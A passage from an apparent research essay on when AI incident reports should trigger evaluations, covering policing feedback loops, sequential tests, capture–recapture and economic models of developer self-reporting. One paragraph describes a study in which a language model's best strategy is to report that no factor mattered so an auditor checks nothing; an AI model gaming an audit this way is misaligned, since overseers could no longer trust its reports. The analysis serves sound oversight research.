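Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In their model, one officer covers two regions, and an urn holds a ball for each recorded incident, red for region A and black for region B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching region. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

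The basic model rests on these assumptions:

- The officer's chance of visiting a region equals its share of the balls.
- The record keeps a count of crimes and no other details.
- The officer discovers crime at the region's true rate, which stays constant.
- Only crimes that the officer discovers enter the record.

If the two regions have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this. Region A's share of visits settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Starting with 50 red balls and 10 black ones, like the reports in the table, region A nearly always ends up with between 70% and 95% of the visits.

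If the crime rates differ at all, the region with more crime is certain to get every visit eventually. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. But this can take a very long time. Under the model's average growth, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour would need about 35 billion discovered crimes before the 11% region received 90% of the visits. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would need fewer than a hundred. When two regions have nearly equal crime rates, the starting counts therefore matter much more in practice than which region eventually gets every visit.

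A simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, reached the same result much faster. The two regions began with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and had about 3.7 and 2.8 drug crimes a day. A correct split would have sent 56.7% of the police to the first region, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100%. This version gradually removed old balls from the urn to imitate software that learns only from recent data. Removing them speeds up the loop because each new incident then makes up a larger part of the record.

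Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both regions, wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally and residents report at the true crime rate, the 11% region gets about 54% of the visits, compared with a correct share of 52%. With rates of 10% and 20%, the 20% region gets 73% instead of 67%. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it.

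That result is fairly encouraging, but it depends on accurate reporting. If two regions have equal crime but the residents of one report it five times as readily, the same equations give that region five-sixths of the visits (the 5 to 1 ratio in the table), whatever the starting counts. Discoveries don't correct the error because they are proportional to the visits.

Simple allocation methods can also create feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both in predictive software and in traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. The direction of the bias depended on the local records, and in some runs the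 extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier studies of other cities.

Evidence from real patrols is more limited. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not follow patrols over the long term, so it neither confirms nor refutes the loop.

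### Correcting for where evaluators looked

Ensign and colleagues remove the loop by discarding some discoveries. If the officer spends 90% of days in region A, they drop 90% of the crimes the officer discovers there and 10% of those from region B. In the table, this rule would keep one-sixth of the 25 discoveries at system A and five-sixths of the 5 at system B, leaving about 4.2 for each.

Evaluators can get the same result without discarding data by dividing each system's discoveries by its share of the effort. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it for surveys in which some people are more likely to be selected than others. For the table, it gives 30 for each system.

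In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn settled close to the true crime rates. The correction also works with existing software because it changes only the software's inputs. When Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol, a commercial system, its simulated allocations stopped drifting and fluctuated around the correct split, though they remained noisy. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a learning algorithm that provably overcomes the feedback loop when its only data are the arrests from its own deployments.

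*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) estimated the cost of this correction in tax audits. It simulated ways of choosing 600 US tax returns a year, using past random audits in which the true result was known. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million but misestimated average underpayment across all taxpayers by 16.4%. Giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection, then correcting the estimate for those chances, recovered $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%. Purely random selection recovered $12.7 million.

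The 0.4% is an average over many simulated runs. Individual estimates from the corrected method had a standard deviation of 31%, against 9% for the method that always picked the riskiest returns. An evaluation office with a handful of cases a year would have even noisier estimates. The correction fails completely for a system that had no chance of selection, because there are no discoveries to reweight. This is one reason to reserve some effort for random audits.

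### When some people report more than others

The correction adjusts for discoveries but leaves reports unadjusted. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when reports are skewed and patrols have no effect on the data. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey in which 13% to 33% of victims, depending on the district, went to the police. A prediction model then chose fifty hot spots a day from the reported crimes.

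Usaquén had the lowest reporting rate of any district and the highest share of residents who had been victims of crime, but it received only 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126.1%. This happened without a feedback loop, so unequal reporting alone can misdirect effort.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but they were often in the wrong parts of the district. Similarly, an AI evaluator who adjusted for the average reporting rate of a chatbot's users might get the total about right while faults that mainly affect Portuguese speakers still looked rare.

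The evaluator would also have to know the reporting rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that counts of reported incidents alone cannot distinguish a low incident rate from a low reporting rate, but found that duplicate reports can. Once a New Yorker reports a damaged street tree, the city knows the problem exists, and the number of further reports per day before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report. If one tree draws twenty more reports in ten days and another draws two, the rates are 2 and 0.2 a day. The average delay before the first report would then be half a day and five days, respectively.

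Using this method, Liu and colleagues found that people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems three times as fast as people in Queens. The method should suit AI faults that persist and affect many users, such as a bad update to a coding tool, if someone can tell which complaints concern the same fault. It then also helps in interpreting a lack of reports, since a fault that draws 0.2 reports a day has a 14% chance of going unreported for ten days. The method can't help with a harm that happens once to one patient, because there will be no duplicate reports.

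### How well the policing model fits AI

The assumption that evaluators make discoveries only where they look fits AI evaluation best. An office has no findings of its own about a system it never tests, so if past findings guide its next choice, it risks the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe. Other testers weaken the loop if they independently choose which systems to test, but not if they all base their choices on the same headlines.

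Of the assumptions, accurate reporting fits AI incidents least well, because the filters that Mengesha and colleagues identify remove most incidents of some kinds and few of others. Ensign and colleagues doubted this assumption even for crime and warned that their remedies might not work if it doesn't hold.

An AI incident report may describe what the user asked, what the system did and which model it ran on, so one report can lead evaluators to test other products built on the same model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared 336 public records of failures by AI agents with InjecAgent, a set of tests in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent. In the records, agents also failed with no attacker present, which those tests did not cover. The registry's compilers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against treating the records as failure rates, but evaluators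 can still use them to decide what to test for.

Constant rates are also unrealistic, because a developer can fix a fault within days of its discovery or introduce a new one with the next update. An evaluator who relied on an old count would keep returning to a repaired system. Forgetting old incidents would help, but it would also speed up the loop.

The policing model of Ensign and colleagues aims to send police to each region in proportion to its share of crime. Evaluation has a different goal, because a patrol protects one neighbourhood for one day, while a single successful evaluation can lead to a fix that protects every user. If three days are enough to find and explain a fault, the most dangerous system needs only three days of evaluation, even if it accounts for 80% of all incidents.

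Finally, the urn model assumes that reports don't depend on what the evaluator does, but developers can change what they report in response to the evaluator's rule. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a language model that reports how much each factor, such as a job applicant's experience, influenced its decision. An auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance and penalises errors. The language model's best strategy is to report that nothing mattered, because then the auditor checks nothing. A developer would have the same incentive to report nothing if its own reports were the only trigger for an evaluation.

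*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that goes unaudited for so long that it concludes the inspector probably lacks the capacity to audit it. Breaking the rules then becomes the firm's best choice. This can happen even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

Search theory suggests some unpredictability as a defence when, as in Lidbetter's review, the person hiding the target may know how the searcher thinks. If all boxes are equally easy to search, the searcher does best by starting at a random box and working through the rest in order, so that no box is a safe place to hide the target.

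## Statistical tests for deciding when reports justify an evaluation

An office with a sound rule for dividing its time must still decide when a set of reports is unusual enough to act on. The simplest trigger is a fixed count, such as twenty reports, but a harmless chatbot that draws two mistaken complaints a month will reach that count in ten months. A trigger of twenty reports per million conversations would adjust for how much a system is used but not for chance, so one or two chance reports can push a little-used system over the limit.

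A count also depends on what is recorded as a single entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's SB 53 has no provision for combining related incidents, whereas EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. This matters for cases like that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. An assessor who scored each image separately might rate every one as moderate and miss how severe they were together.

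### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty if the evaluator runs it once, on an amount of data set in advance. But reports keep arriving, and an evaluator who repeats the test every week risks another false alarm each time. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is practically certain. This happens because the group's share of reports fluctuates by chance, and the evaluator acts the first time it crosses the test's threshold, even if it would later have fallen back.

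Sequential tests let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of after a set number of trials. The classic one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts to check whether an update has made an AI agent worse. For a stream of reports, the most important property is anytime validity. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as "anytime-valid" if its chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even with endless data.

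### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use anytime-valid tests to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of the reports is at most β times its share of the system's users, where β is a number the evaluator picks.

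A group can file too many reports for its size because the system harms it more or because its members complain more readily:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative readiness to report

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative readiness is the group's number of reports per incident, including false reports, divided by the average number. Evaluators rarely know a group's relative readiness, but they may be willing to assume it is at most b. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its relative harm is then at least β/b. In an example from Dai and colleagues, no group's relative readiness exceeds 1.25, and one group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. That group's rate of harm is therefore at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

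The groups can also be non-demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and an AI evaluator could likewise compare versions of a model. This would be easier than comparing users by age or race, because a developer knows what share of conversations each version handled but may know little about its users.

### A worked example

Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and evaluators assume that these users report harm at most 1.5 times as readily as the average user. If the chatbot harms Portuguese speakers no more than anyone else, they should file at most 15% of the reports. The evaluators test this against a share of 30%, which they would expect if Portuguese speakers reported 1.5 times as readily and also suffered twice the average harm.

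The evidence starts at 1. A report from a Portuguese speaker is twice as likely under a 30% share as under a 15% share, so each one multiplies the evidence by 2. Every other report multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. The evaluators act if the evidence ever reaches 20.

| Reports from Portuguese speakers, out of 30 | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 30% | 9 |
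| 10 | 33% | 21 |
| 12 | 40% | 124 |

Twelve reports out of thirty are far more than enough to justify an evaluation, but nine are too few. Nine would be significant in an ordinary test run once on exactly thirty reports, because a group with a 15% share would file nine or more only about 3% of the time. The standard here is stricter because it allows a check after every report.

The threshold of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the evaluators check the evidence. If the true share is 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85) = 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. If the true share is below 15%, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

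A fixed multiplier works well only if the evaluators have guessed the size of the problem roughly right. If the true share is 30%, the evidence typically reaches 20 after about 40 reports. If it is 20%, Portuguese speakers still suffer at least a third more harm than average, but the evidence tends to shrink as reports come in and may never reach 20. The betting-style test that Dai and colleagues recommend avoids this by adjusting the size of the bet after each report. They prove that it will eventually detect any group whose true share exceeds the limit.

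Testing many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm, so the trigger has to be higher. It becomes the number of groups divided by the permitted risk of a false alarm. At a 5% risk, that is 20 for one group and 580 for 29 groups. Because the evidence grows by multiplication, the number of reports needed rises much less than the trigger does. A group with a true share of 30% would need about 90 reports to reach 580, roughly twice as many as it would need to reach 20.

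### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Later research had established that the risk was concentrated in young men. The tests compared 29 groups by age and sex, with a 10% risk of any false alarm. The researchers assumed that no group filed false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, so if a group's share of reports was more than double its share of vaccinations, that would mean some real harm.

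Applied to the reports in the order they arrived, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. With a limit of three times the group's share instead of two, the dates would have been April 5 and May 15. The result didn't depend only on the order in which the reports arrived, since the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of 100 random reshufflings.

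This is good evidence that the tests can find a real problem with few reports, but the researchers looked only at myocarditis, which they already knew to be a side effect. They suggest that doctors' early case studies could have pointed a database's administrator to it at the time. They also had to multiply separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

The mortgage data were a harder test. Journalists had found racial disparities in US lending decisions from 2019, even among applicants whose debts were low for their income. Dai and colleagues used applications made to three of the largest lenders, divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated complaints from rejected applicants. They defined harm as the refusal of a loan to someone with healthy finances.

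In one simulation, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed 638 reports on average to flag a group, and the first group it flagged suffered 1.70 times the average harm. With β at 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports, and in one of the 100 trials it had not flagged any group after 40,000. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without new data.

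Another simulation reversed the pattern, so that 90% of rejected applicants with the worst finances complained but only 10% of those with healthy finances did. Most complaints were then about refusals that did not count as the harm. Some groups' ratio of reports to harm reached 2.7 times the average, well above the ceilings the researchers had assumed. With β at 1.6, a faster but less rigorous test flagged groups after 271 reports on average, but those groups suffered only 1.05 times the average harm. The betting test took 1,688 reports and flagged groups that suffered 1.71 times the average. The betting test may have identified more heavily harmed groups partly because of the data, since groups that lenders often refused for poor finances may also have been the ones they refused despite good finances. The test guarantees only that a flagged group files too many reports, and it provides no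 way to check whether those reports are true.

These numbers also limit who can run such a test on an AI system. Allmendinger and colleagues had 1,901 public incidents, spread over many companies and years. The incidents involving a single chatbot would rarely be enough to compare dozens of groups of users. A popular product's feedback button could collect enough reports in a day, but the developer holds those reports.

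### Tests on public posts, and harms that a test of shares misses

Public posts are one alternative. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* applied anytime-valid tests to 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A test run in hindsight raised an alert as early as October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the trend.

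The alert depended on how well software could recognise a post about therapy. Categories learned from the first 16 weeks of posts produced no alert, while categories relearned in April 2024 did. The researchers also knew which topic would turn out to matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off alerts at about the same time, but they probably wouldn't have led anyone to open an evaluation. A rise in therapy posts is also not the same as a rise in incidents, since about a fifth of these posts described a benefit. The test detected a change in how people used ChatGPT, which could justify a closer look but doesn't establish harm.

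The Reddit test compared each topic with its own past, whereas the vaccine and mortgage tests compared groups. Comparing groups would miss an update that makes a chatbot equally worse for everyone, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same. To detect such a change, evaluators would need to compare the new version with the old one while both are running, or with an earlier rate of reports per conversation, much as drug-safety offices compare side effects with historical rates.

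People can also manufacture evidence. The guarantee assumes that reports are independent, but in the worked example one angry user could take the evidence to 32 by sending five Portuguese-language complaints in a row at the start. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, acknowledge that attempts to game the system, including coordinated floods of complaints (review bombing), could make reports unusable. They also note that some problems aren't statistical. If an agent has broken into another company's servers, an office shouldn't wait for thirty reports, so it needs a separate rule that lets one sufficiently serious report trigger an evaluation.

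### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

The results of these tests depend heavily on b, the ceiling on readiness to report, so evaluators would do better to measure it than to guess. If several people report the same fault, they can measure it with the duplicate-report method that Liu and colleagues applied to New York's street trees. The estimate depends on when the analyst stops counting duplicates. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would count no duplicates, whatever the true rate.

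In New York, the method put the average delay before someone first reported a hazardous tree at 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the delays were 111 and 221 days. A city that answers complaints in the order they arrive will therefore serve Manhattan sooner, even if it treats every complaint equally.

The reporting rate also gives an estimate of how many faults nobody reported. Suppose users report each chatbot fault of a certain kind at an average rate of 0.2 times a day, and each fault lasts five days before an update happens to remove it. About 37% of these faults (e^(−0.2 × 5)) will go unreported, so 63 reported faults suggest a total of about 100.

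The method works only if people report independently. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs or food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. With AI systems, a popular post about a fault can prompt hundreds of others to report it. The estimated reporting rate is then too high, and the estimated number of unreported faults is too low. A notice that the developer already knows about the problem has the opposite effect, because people stop reporting it. Duplicates are also hard to recognise when users describe the same fault differently, such as when one writes that the chatbot "got lazy" and another sends a broken spreadsheet.

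### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

If a single list has no duplicates, evaluators can compare two lists using capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. To count fish, for example, ecologists mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one database holds 40 incidents involving a system, another holds 25, and 10 appear in both. The second database then holds a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also holds a quarter of all incidents, there are 100 in total. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official and church records of deaths, estimates the missing cases with an equivalent formula, multiplying the number found only in the first list by the number found only in the second and dividing by the number in both. Here that gives 30 × 15 / 10 = 45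 missing incidents, in addition to the 55 on file.

The calculation assumes that every incident is equally easy to catch and that appearing in one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other. The first assumption is badly wrong for AI incidents. If another 900 incidents drew so little attention that neither database could have recorded them, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

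The second assumption fails when both databases copy the same developer disclosures. Suppose eight of the ten shared incidents are in both databases only because the developer announced them. Those eight are not evidence of how well either database finds incidents for itself. Without them, the lists have 32 and 17 entries with 2 in common, which implies 272 incidents, or 280 with the eight put back. The original estimate therefore missed almost two-thirds of the total because of copying. If the developer had announced all ten, there would be no independent overlap from which to calculate a total.

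A developer could therefore make public records look more complete, even unintentionally, by publicising some incidents, which both databases then copy, and disclosing nothing about the rest. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe the entries in the AI Incident Database as typically news events, and the OECD's monitor collects news headlines, so one widely covered announcement can easily end up in both.

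Epidemiologists also face this problem. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, took its second list from microbiologists whom the law already required to report cases to the first. It warned that this could make the disease look rarer, and the official register more complete, than they really were. If two lists instead tend to cover different cases, for example because one draws on English-language news and the other on Chinese, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of work deaths in Norway, states that researchers cannot directly test whether two lists are independent.

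A third list helps in principle, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. But *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that three lists can fail badly when one source passes cases to another. It compared treatment, arrest and probation lists of people in England with serious drug problems. Police and probation officers refer people to treatment, which put many people on two lists even though the two sources hadn't found them independently.

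The three lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models, each with different assumptions about how the lists were related, fitted the data perfectly but gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The standard procedure would have led to the last estimate, which experts considered impossible. Adding a fourth list, from prisons, raised the estimate to 1.6 million. Jones and colleagues conclude that choosing between the models requires knowing how cases move between the lists.

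Statistical corrections do little when entries are copied between two lists. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* used an alternative, Chao's lower bound, which is less sensitive to dependence between lists. For the two AI databases, Chao's method gives about 106 incidents instead of 100, still far below 280.

It would help more if databases recorded each entry's source, so that analysts could remove copied disclosures before comparing the lists. Even then, an estimate based on only two shared incidents would be very rough, because one more or one fewer would change it from 280 to about 190 or 550. When copying is the main problem, evaluators can still treat the uncorrected estimate of 100 as a minimum, which means at least 45 incidents are probably missing. But an estimate close to the number already on file would not be a reason to stop looking.

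## Models of when a developer reports its own incidents

If public lists of incidents copy developers' announcements, their completeness depends on what developers choose to disclose. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly those of companies that know of a defect or have broken a rule. Their models treat a company as a single decision-maker that compares costs, and leave out conscience, office politics and panic.

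### The choice between reporting and silence

A developer that cares only about money will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of discovery

In an invented case, a developer finds in its logs that its chatbot gave several hundred users a dangerous dose of a common medicine. Reporting this would cost the developer $8 million: $5 million in staff time and delayed releases while evaluators examine the chatbot, and $3 million in bad publicity. If the developer doesn't report it, there is a 30% chance that someone will find out, which would cost the developer $16 million, including a $1 million fine for failing to report, the most that California can impose per violation. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $16 million = $4.8 million, so the developer stays silent because reporting would cost more.

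The developer would report if the chance of discovery rose above 50%, because the expected cost of silence would then exceed the $8 million cost of reporting (0.5 × $16 million = $8 million). It would also report if the fine exceeded about $11.7 million, since 0.3 × ($15 million + $11.7 million) is about $8 million. It would do the same if reporting cost less than $4.8 million. Doubling the fine to $2 million would add only $0.3 million to the expected cost of silence.

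The authority has little control over publicity, but it decides how demanding the evaluation is. If publicity costs this developer $3 million, it will report only when the evaluation costs it less than $1.8 million. Requiring a burdensome evaluation after every self-report therefore discourages reporting.

Suppose ten developers each know of one such incident, and the incidents' chances of being discovered are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.

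| Cost of the evaluation | Total cost of reporting | Chance of discovery above which developers report | Reports | Reported incidents that outsiders would have found anyway, on average | Incidents revealed only by the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $5 million | 31% | 7 | 4.55 | 2.45 |
| $5 million | $8 million | 50% | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| $10 million | $13 million | 81% | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

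When the evaluation costs $5 million, five developers report incidents, but outsiders would have found all but 1.25 of these anyway. The reports may still be useful, because a self-report can arrive earlier than a newspaper story and include logs. But they are a poor sample of what goes wrong, since developers report the incidents that others were likely to notice.

A cheap evaluation may miss the cause of a fault. Suppose a $10 million evaluation explains 90% of reported faults and a $2 million one explains half. If the developer reports two of the ten faults when evaluations are expensive and seven when they are cheap, the expensive evaluations explain 1.8 faults on average and the cheap ones 3.5. In this example the extra reports outweigh the lost thoroughness, though other figures could reverse that.

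Reporting can also expose trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. But the chance of discovery rises as outsiders get better at searching, so a developer considering silence has to allow for what they may find later. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025, earlier than any incident that developers had disclosed.

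### Lower penalties for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can induce companies to confess without making harmful behaviour any cheaper. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have caused a certain harm. The authority examines 10% of companies, chosen at random, and fines those responsible $20 million. The argument then runs as follows:

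1. A company that caused the harm expects to pay 10% of $20 million, or $2 million on average.
2. The authority offers to accept $2 million, or slightly less, from any company that reports itself. It keeps the $20 million fine for those it catches.
3. All 200 companies report, because silence is no cheaper.
4. Causing harm still costs $2 million on average, so companies have as much reason to avoid it as before.
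5. The authority no longer has to examine the 200. It examines 10% of the other 800, which means 80 examinations instead of 100.

Risk-averse companies also gain, because they pay $2 million for certain instead of facing a one in ten chance of losing $20 million.

The fourth step answers the usual objection that leniency rewards bad behaviour. The fifth step fits AI incidents less well. In the model, an examination only establishes whether a company caused the harm, so a confession makes it unnecessary. When a developer reports that its chatbot recommended dangerous doses, someone still has to find out why. A confession therefore saves the authority less, and the developer must also take the cost of the evaluation into account when deciding whether to confess.

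The developer in the earlier example would pay no fine if it reported, but it still prefers silence, so a safe harbour that only reduced fines would not change its decision. The authority would have to make the evaluation cheaper for developers that report or make silence more expensive.

Kaplow and Shavell also considered harms of different sizes, where a company might report a minor harm to hide a worse one. Under the best policy, the authority examines silent companies most often, companies that report minor harm less often, and companies that report the worst harm not at all. Suppose the maximum penalty is $20 million, and companies that report their harm pay $1 million for minor harm and $4 million for the worst. The authority should then examine 20% of the silent companies and about 16% of those that report minor harm. A company that caused the worst harm expects to pay $4 million whatever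 it reports, so it gains nothing by lying.

Kaplow and Shavell's model is almost the reverse of incident-triggered evaluation, which examines companies that report and not those that stay silent. Examinations in their model test a company's honesty, while an incident evaluation is meant to find the cause of a fault. An office may need to do both, so that companies can't avoid examination by staying silent.

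The reduced penalty should also depend on how likely the authority was to discover the incident without the company's report. A company that confesses should pay 10% of the full penalty if the chance of discovery was 10%, and 70% if the chance was 70%, perhaps because a journalist had already called. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about suspects who confess before or after the police have gathered evidence.

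Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some people still don't report themselves. The discount for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or they may know that detection is unlikely in their case. Some may not realise they have anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell also observed that, in practice, discounts are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below one.

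The authority also has to pay to process a report from every company that confesses, including those it would never have caught. If it examines 10% of companies, self-reporting saves money only when an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. That is probably true of a serious AI incident, but it may not be true of a trivial near miss that an evaluator could check in an hour.

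### Why silence is not always bad news

Companies might report even without a legal duty if customers assumed the worst about those that said nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a seller who can withhold facts but cannot lie. A buyer who can tell that the seller is withholding something assumes that it is very unfavourable, so the seller does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

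Suppose ten chatbots have incident rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per million conversations, and each developer knows its own rate. If all ten stay silent, customers assume each chatbot has the average rate, 5.5. The developers with rates of 1 to 5 then gain by publishing. The remaining rates average 8, so the developers with rates of 6 and 7 publish as well. The average among the rest is now 9, so the developer with a rate of 8 publishes, and then the one with 9. Only the developer with the highest rate is left, and customers can infer its rate from its silence.

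The process stops early if some developers don't know their own rates. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information that would affect only the share price. Economists took from this work the explanation that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

The example changes if it includes ten more developers with the same spread of rates, none of which has measured its rate. These ten have nothing to publish, and their average rate is 5.5. The developers that know their rates are 1 to 6 still publish, but those with rates of 7 to 10 now stay silent, because customers can't distinguish them from the ten that never measured. Customers assume that a silent developer has the average rate of all fourteen, about 6.4. A developer that knows its rate is 7 would therefore look worse if it published, and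 the one with a rate of 10 benefits most from staying silent. Customers also slightly overestimate the average rate of the developers that never measured.

An evaluator faces the same difficulty as these customers, because a developer that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may be hiding what it found. If the evaluator knew which developers search their logs thoroughly, it could rule out the second explanation for those developers and ask to see their search results to check whether they had found any incidents.

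People don't always assume the worst when a company stays silent, even if it must have the information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the responding players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a company withheld.

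The securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied fit this account. Their results suggest that companies' disclosures come to reflect a harm only where someone can hold the company to account for it. The researchers propose linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices, which could show whether the harms missing from the filings cost the companies nothing. This would come close to testing the calculation above directly. If undisclosed harms turned out to be expensive, either the companies misjudged the costs or something else kept them from disclosing.

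### The incentive not to look

A legal duty to disclose applies only to what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such a duty can discourage companies from learning about the risks of their products.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a fault, and it can pay to search for one. It would earn $12 million if customers knew the system was sound and $2 million if they knew it was faulty. If the law requires disclosure and the developer does not search, customers know it is not hiding a result, and it earns $6 million. If it searches, it must publish either result, so it would earn $7 million on average. The search is therefore worth $1 million to the developer.

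If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that stays silent earns less, say $5 million, because customers suspect that some silent developers are hiding a fault. But a developer that searches can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, so it earns an average of (12 + 5)/2 = $8.5 million. Searching therefore adds $3.5 million, before the cost of the search. If the search costs $2 million, the developer will search only when disclosure is voluntary.

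Polinsky and Shavell prove that companies in their model always gain more from a search under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, unless the companies must compensate everyone they harm. They conclude that either system can be better for society. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that companies search more and so publish more good news, which helps customers choose. That advantage is not much use to an evaluation office, which needs the bad news that companies would keep to themselves.

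The model also leaves out an important reason to search for faults, which is to fix them. Companies in the model decide how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is, so they cannot repair a fault they discover. A real developer can often fix a chatbot within days and prevent further harm, which makes searching more valuable under any disclosure rule.

Under strict liability, companies pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't care about the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This exception is unlikely to cover many AI incidents, because people often don't know that an AI system harmed them.

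The earlier example shows how a large fine can make the incentive worse. Suppose the developer had never searched its logs. If someone else discovered the dangerous doses, the developer would owe no fine for failing to report them, because it hadn't known about them. Its expected cost would be 0.3 × 15 = $4.5 million. If it knew and stayed silent, its expected cost would be $4.8 million, which is $0.3 million more at the current fine.

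If the fine rose to $12 million, a developer that knew of the doses would report them, at a cost of $8 million. Staying ignorant would still cost $4.5 million, so knowing would now cost $3.5 million more. The larger fine leads developers that have already looked to report, but it gives the others more reason not to look. They will look only if finding the fault early saves them more than $3.5 million, or if the law also requires them to search.

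Polinsky and Shavell note that a disclosure duty would do no such damage if the government could perfectly regulate how companies look for risks. Real rules are narrower. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A rule requiring AI developers to search their logs would also have to specify what to look for, and it would work worst for kinds of fault nobody had seen before.

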